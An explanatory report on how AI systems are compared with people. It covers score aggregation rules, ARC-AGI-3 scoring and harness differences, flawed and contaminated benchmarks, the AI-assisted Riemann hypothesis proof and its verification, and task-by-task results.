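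### Averages against minimums

When a test covers several abilities, someone has to combine the results. Taking the average lets a strength make up for a weakness, but taking the minimum doesn't. The table shows how two invented systems score under five rules for combining results, with the human median set at 50 for every ability.

| Rule | Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | All ten abilities at 60 |
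| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 90 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 |
| Human median on most abilities | pass | pass |
| Human median on all ten | fail | pass |

The first system has a much higher average, but only the second reaches the human median in every area. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if it had no long-term memory storage.

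Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that runs from lenient to strict:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest score.

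Fourati applied it to the ten-ability scores, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure. The result fell to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −1. Averaging over p from −1 to 1 gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for GPT-5's zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he used a tiny positive number. Using 1% would have given about 39%. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. Two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing, so this is weak support. His main point doesn't depend on this comparison, because an ordinary average does hide GPT-5's zero.

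*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule, under which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of abilities passes a threshold. Such rules catch serious gaps, but they can be harsher than they look. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, but it can't be more than half. Most people would therefore fail a test that required the human median on all ten, which is odd for a definition of human-level.

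A low minimum on each ability avoids most of this problem. If passing meant beating the bottom 2% of people on every ability, about 82% of people would pass even if the abilities were unrelated, and more would pass if the abilities tended to go together. A system with no long-term memory would still fail.

A claim can also state what share of failures is acceptable. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a measure that amounts to the highest score a system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks, where δ is the tolerated share of failures. For the invented system with nine perfect abilities and one zero, counting each ability as one task, this measure is 100 if δ is 10% and 0 if δ is 5%. The choice of δ should depend on how much harm a failure would do, so it should be much lower for drug doses, where errors can kill people, than for film recommendations, where they are a nuisance.

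### Whether "human" names a standard at all

Majumdar thinks that no choice of average or threshold can make "human-level intelligence" a workable definition, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. There is also no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed limit on time or equipment. He calls the phrase "a sociological comparison". He adds that people aren't general problem solvers either, since they are very bad at large-scale arithmetic and good at conversation largely because they grew up with it.

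Aguilera Briones makes a related objection, using rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. It did not support the claim under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability checklist or Chollet's learning efficiency, and the economic definition required evidence about replacing workers that wasn't available. A single researcher did all the scoring, and newer models might get different verdicts, but the finding that the same systems can count as AGI under one definition and not under another doesn't depend on the exact scores.

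Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI won't end the argument, because people who choose a definition are also choosing what to value. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who can check the result. These questions clearly apply to OpenAI's charter, since the company would benefit from announcing that it had met its own standard, although that doesn't make the standard wrong.

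A claim can supply the missing standard by specifying the sample of people and the conditions. Doctors do something similar with children's heights. No single height is the human height, but a doctor can still say that a girl is taller than 60% of four-year-old girls in her country. The procedure that Burnell and colleagues propose would allow the same kind of comparison for reasoning or memory. Majumdar's own framework allows for this, because in it a claim about AGI becomes meaningful once it specifies the tasks, how often each one occurs, the measure of success and the resources available.

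This reply works only for claims about performance on the tasks tested. Majumdar proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. If a system is allowed to fail 5% of tasks and fails 4.9%, a slightly larger share of hard tasks is enough to put it over the limit. The reply also doesn't settle which sample to use, so the tenant and the translation agency can still reasonably choose different ones.

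For the tenancy agreements, a complete claim might read: "The system translated 50 agreements, with an hour and one attempt for each and no outside help. Its average score was higher than that of the median translator among 200 working professionals, and it scored below 60 on only one agreement." These numbers are also invented, but a second team could check a claim like this by repeating the test.

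## How a benchmark score is produced, and what can distort it

To turn a test like the one with the tenancy agreements into a benchmark, its makers choose the tasks and write an answer, or a program that checks answers, for each one. Whoever runs the test connects a model to a harness, collects the output, grades it and averages the grades. To compare the model with people, someone also has to measure a human baseline. Choices at any of these steps can change the result, sometimes by more than a new generation of models does.

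ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, illustrates these steps well. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Choosing the tasks

The test consists of 135 small games, or *environments*, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to discover, for example, which shapes move and where they need to go. A model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and human testers got the same information. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

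The foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people attempting each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. The designers revised or dropped the others.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way is a sensible way to find out what AI systems lack, but it also means that at least one person can solve each game, and that AI systems will probably do worse than they would on random puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The score revealed a real weakness, but it was a poor measure of how models compared with people in general.

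### Turning moves into a score

The foundation scores how efficiently a system plays as well as whether it finishes. The score for a level is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system used, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among testers who completed that level. Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on other levels.

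Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. The table shows an invented playthrough.

| Level | Baseline actions | Actions used | Level score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.9 out of a possible 15, so the system gets 33% for this game. If the foundation simply counted completed levels, the same playthrough would earn 80%. Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The final score is the average over all games.

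Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning text between two moves without losing points. To limit costs, the foundation stops a run that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. By then, finishing the level would earn a score of at most about 4% on it, but because the levels come in order, the system also can't attempt the later ones.

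### Two harnesses on the same day

The difference between Astra's two scores comes mainly from what the harness kept between moves. With the *Standard harness*, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The *Provider Adapter* also kept Astra's hidden reasoning text and used OpenAI's *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the same 55 unpublished games.

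| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores therefore also come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it scored lower at low effort than at none, so these runs are too irregular to support fine distinctions between settings.

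OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on almost every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

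According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons between companies. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score is better for comparing a product with a person, because human testers can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

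The settings in the Provider Adapter are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. But when someone builds a harness for these particular games, some of the credit for the score belongs to the builder. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on a different game. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

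Choosing the best of several runs also raises a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but the 99% in their title is self-reported, comes from the public games, and combines two models.

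News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

Newer results show the same gap between harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, so the Provider Adapter scores alone would mislead a reader about which model does best under equal conditions.

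### Why people solve every game but average 48%

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures can both be true because the 100% means that at least two testers completed each game, not that any one person completed them all.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt on the 25 public games. All 10 people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. In total, testers completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

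The scoring rule lowers the average further, because testers got nothing for levels they hadn't completed and many who finished lost points for extra moves. The baseline is the median among people who completed a level, so about half of them did no better than that. Someone who used one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would get 44% for the level. OpenAI benefits from a low human average, which makes its models look better, but ARC Prize's own counts make an average near 48% quite plausible.

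To score 100%, a system must therefore complete every game about as efficiently as the typical successful player, which is a much higher standard than the average tester reached. The average tester's 48% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the released logs cover the public games, and the private ones are harder for both people and AI. But if the average tester would do no better on the harder games, Astra outscored the average tester even with the Standard harness.

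The launch claim that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels refers to Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. The baseline is the median among members of the public who completed each level. Astra used about 52% fewer actions per level on average, but its cheapest run with the Provider Adapter cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

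### Faulty questions and graders

ARC-AGI-3 is simple to grade because the game records whether the player has won. Grading is harder for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass tests it can't see.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers had checked each problem, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them.

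In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the 500. If passing any of them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show progress.

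OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken, according to NeuronFeed. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

Such errors often lower scores, because the grader rejects correct answers. They can also change which model ranks first, if one model's answer happens to match what a badly designed test requires, or if the answer was in its training data.

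### When the answers are in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model has trained on the questions or answers of a test. To measure its effect, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) deliberately contaminated a model in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's. A search of the training data for exact copies of the questions would have missed the reworded ones.

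This experiment shows how large the effect can be in an extreme case, when a model is deliberately trained on a whole test. It doesn't measure the usual effect, which should be smaller when only a few stray copies of the test appear among trillions of training tokens.

Commercial models have seen some test answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, and all three recalled details of the original human-written solutions to some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced the code change and its exact line numbers. The models might have been able to solve these problems without having seen the answers, so this doesn't show how many points contamination added. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems, about 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

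Keeping questions private prevents this kind of memorisation, but may not be enough if they closely resemble public ones, as they did in the older ARC tests. A developer could ask a model to write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program, and train on the worked solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of plain numbers and correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC material, but doesn't show how much that helped.

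### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test can have fair questions, no leaks and a perfect grader, and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A spelling test, for example, may measure spelling very well but have very low construct validity as a test of writing ability.

In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measures of something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, that has no agreed definition. Only about 16% of the 445 used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

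The missing statistics matter because a test contains only a sample of the possible tasks. For a test with n questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. A second model that scores 82% may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question can reduce the uncertainty, but readers can't do this from a table that gives only the two averages.

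ARC-AGI-3 is more clearly defined than most benchmarks, since ARC Prize says exactly what it means by efficiency. It is less certain whether efficiency in these games reflects general intelligence. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that saturating it wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of what people do at work or at home.

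A higher ARC score is weak evidence of broader ability when a system's developers have prepared it for the puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the benchmark's semi-private set in May 2025. The two question sets differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the small model certainly can't do most of what o3 could.

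### Harder tests replace solved ones

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers then write a harder one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine more rules, and ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026 with games.

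ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows what this does to the impression a model gives. These are the scores of one model, Claude Opus 5, at its "high" effort setting in July 2026:

| Benchmark | Score |
| --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 88.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |

Companies and journalists pay most attention to the newest test, where models still differ because the tasks are at the limit of what they can do. This comparison leaves out tasks that nearly every model can handle and tasks that nobody has turned into a test. Opus 5 scores 30% on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but neither score measures what share of human abilities it has.

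The same process makes it hard to see progress over several years. A chart that follows only the newest benchmark would show scores falling from near 90% to below 1% in March 2026, although no model had become worse. ARC-AGI-3 is close to saturation when models use the Provider Adapter. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas.

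### Which defences work

Private questions work best when they also differ from anything public. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 easy games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, with different mechanics. It doesn't put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The Duke harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, which is good evidence that testing on unfamiliar games exposes narrow preparation.

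Independent runs help too, because an outside tester can use the same settings for every company and publish weak results as well as strong ones. Conditions can still differ, though. ARC Prize had so little time with Opus 5 that it tested it on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort setting. ARC Prize now publishes both harness scores, which is more useful than arguing over which one is real.

Neither measure repairs bad questions. Repairing them requires people who know the subject, and the SWE-bench Verified audit suggests that even three reviewers per problem can miss many flaws. SWE-bench Pro seems to have reduced memorization without fixing the problem of bad questions. In OpenAI's checks, no model could recite a complete solution from it word for word, but the company later estimated that nearly a third of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

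Keeping a benchmark's questions completely secret also rules out testing the best-known models. The weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are private, so anyone who tests them has to send the company the questions. The foundation uses 55 of its private games to test these models and accepts a small risk that the games will leak. It reserves the other 55 for its competition, whose winning entries can run offline. The best of those entries scored 72.56% in 2026.

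## Where AI systems stand against people, task by task

A benchmark's makers need to know the answers in advance, but nobody knows the answers to open problems in research mathematics. The strongest evidence of what AI systems can do there therefore comes from new proofs rather than test scores. The most famous of these is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outsiders have checked unusually thoroughly.

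### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the error in such estimates to the *zeta function*:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

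Here s can be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum converges only when the real part is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values. Riemann's hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers.

If that is true, the estimate can never be far wrong. Writing π(x) for the actual number of primes up to x, the hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards:

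|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

(The π on the right is the usual constant, about 3.14.) For a million, the limit on the error is about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the actual error is about 130. Anyone can check one case like this, but a proof has to cover all of them.

In August 2026 AI didn't seem close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve it, and Claude failed but found a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, according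 to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Levent Alpöge released the full proof six weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting that behaves much like the whole numbers. Roughly, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each solution he wanted to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so this limits the number of solutions. But the method relies on a tool from calculus that Alpöge couldn't use in the original setting.

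To get around this, he applied transformations one after another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he says the idea was his and the number of steps came from Claude. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the transformations are called theta lifts and that Claude suggested a series of length √X, where X is a quantity in the argument.

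Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one central idea, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. This is a familiar technique in number theory. For example, a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size, so if you can show that it's smaller than a million, it has to be zero.

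It's hard to divide the credit more precisely, because nearly all the evidence comes from Alpöge. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes.

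Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's record stock market debut, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. That's a reason for caution about how he divides the credit, but it matters much less to whether the proof is right, because he published the files and other people could run them.

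### Who checked the proof

Lean checks a proof with a small program called the *kernel*, which applies basic rules of logic to every step. Lean has had bugs. But people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

A kernel can check that the code proves the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore checked the proof against four criteria that a mathematics blog had published eight days before the announcement. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent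 tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked all 175,187 modules of the code and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like.

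### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one of its files had any comments. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument made up 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried deleting everything the main theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

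On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff published two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people gave direction and suggestions. Sernau said they expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for things to simplify, and condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

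An outside programmer complained that when Anthropic published, he had finished about 70% of the same job in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan. Nobody has confirmed this. If it's true, a publicly available model could also do much of the shortening, though it had a finished proof to work from.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and that his tools found no errors. It also reports that Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking when he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure the press repeated widely.

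### What people still haven't reviewed

No mathematician had read the full proof when the short versions came out, according to ITHome. Rubinstein's explanation, which he wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI. No independent person had fully reviewed them at the end of November, according to Root.cz. An extension to further functions by the group Axiom Math assumes three outside results, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly.

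The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. As of 4 December, the institute hadn't decided on the prize, according to *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

None of this is much reason to doubt the theorem, but it matters for what mathematicians have learned. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he doesn't understand the proof yet but expects it to satisfy him. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

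On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a competing proof, still incomplete, that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives its length as 900 pages. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If the proof holds up, it would show that one person could prove the hypothesis without AI in about 12 years.

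The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will look back on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). He seems right about speed, and AI has also helped to solve hundreds of other open problems since September. It's less clear that AI has overtaken people in mathematics as a whole, which includes choosing what to work on and explaining why a result is true. Alpöge chose the starting point for this proof, and the work of explaining it has barely begun.

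### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that each have a definite answer. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. There's no human score to compare this with. Specialists wrote the problems, so somebody could solve each one, but we don't know how many a typical professor of mathematics would solve in a month.

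GPQA Diamond is a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. On the wider set it comes from, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a curve to the best model scores on GPQA Diamond up to December 2025, and the curve levels off at 92%. So a year ago the best models were already well ahead of specialists on this kind of question, although scientists' work rarely involves choosing from four given answers.

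In programming, the comparison depends on the size of the task. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, within the same five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11. Those problems are short and self-contained, and a program marks the answers. On larger software tasks, models have plenty of room for improvement. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored 39.0% on SWE-sweep. But we can't say whether such scores are above or below human level without programmers' scores on the same tasks.

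### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The donation result is more convincing, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up. The reference group is also strong. But the paper is a preprint, and persuading a stranger to give to charity differs from talking your brother out of a bad investment, which depends a good deal on his already trusting you.

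In forecasting, an AI system has won the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament in which entrants give probabilities for future events. Metaculus compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

Sᵢ = 100 × (ln pᵢ − average of ln pⱼ over the other forecasters)

Here pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to what happened. If you said 80% and everyone else said 60%, you gain about 29 points if the event happens and lose about 69 if it doesn't. You score zero on questions you skip, and your points add up over the tournament.

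This scoring makes it hard to win with one bold, lucky guess, but it rewards covering every question and updating often, which is much easier for software than for someone with a job. So the win is good evidence that the system was a better tournament forecaster than the people who entered, but weaker evidence that it would beat the best of them on a single question both had studied carefully. The entrants also chose to take part, so they aren't a sample of professional analysts.

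### Images, space and physical work

There is much less evidence here. GPT-5 scored low on vision in the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, which showed a real weakness in 2025, but every leading model of December 2026 is newer than GPT-5, so its score is a poor guide to them.

On spatial puzzles the newest models do well, at least when the world is a grid, as it is in ARC-AGI-3.

A language model can explain how to bleed a radiator, but a person or a machine has to turn the valve. A robot that uses a language model also needs cameras, motors and software to control its movements, so its failures may have little to do with the model. The tests in this section involve no physical tasks, so their scores don't measure how an AI system compares with a plumber.

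### Prose, social judgement and trick questions

For long prose, the only evidence is users' opinions, such as Kelsey Piper's low opinion of the models' fiction. In a proper comparison, readers would judge stories without knowing whether a model or a person wrote them, and researchers would have to specify whether the people were novelists or office workers.

Burnell and colleagues pointed out that social judgement is another gap. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in five-minute chats, and the persuasion results show that AI systems can influence people. Neither result shows whether a model can work out that a colleague who says "fine" is annoyed, or who should hear about a redundancy first.

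Trick questions go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced the fix for "strawberry" in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 made the "cranberry" mistake, so a screenshot of either is weak evidence about the models people use now.

Counting long rows of identical items, such as the letter "a", is a better-documented weakness. In Dai and Fan's 2026 tests, even Claude Fable 5 got only to 317. An adult with a pencil should get further, though some would get bored and make mistakes. Fable 5.2 may do better than Fable 5, but none of these simple failures has a reported rate for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

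### The results in one table

| Task | System and date | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research maths | Internal version of Claude, steered by an expert, November 2026 | All earlier attempts since 1859 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Hard maths problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No human score | 97.6% |
| Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Best models, end of 2025 | Specialists, 65% on the wider set | Levelling off near 92% |
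| Contest programming (ICPC) | OpenAI models, September 2025 | Best university team, 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Larger software tasks (SWE-sweep) | Gemini 4 Neon with Google's harness, November 2026 | No human score | 39.0% |
| Raising donations | AI systems, June 2026 | Professional canvassers | Nearly three times as effective |
| Forecasting | Winner of the Metaculus Cup | People who entered | First place |
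| Unfamiliar grid games (ARC-AGI-3) | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Typical successful player, about 100% | 70.3% or 100%, depending on harness |
| Reading images | GPT-5, 2025 | Well-educated adult, 10 points | 4 points |
| Physical work | No score | No human score | Unknown |
| Fiction | Several models, November 2026 | A published novelist | Worse, in one reader's opinion |
| Social judgement | No score | No human score | Unknown |
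| Counting identical items | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | An adult with a pencil (assumed) | Lost count at 317 |

The top half of the table has most of the good results and most of the tasks that people can mark quickly. This fits the way developers train models, because a task that is hard to mark is hard to train for. It is also hard to test, so models may be good at some of the tasks with blank entries.

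### Do the strengths go together?

Someone who reads that an AI system has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis may assume that it's brilliant at everything. This kind of guess has some basis with people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences between people on a set of tests.

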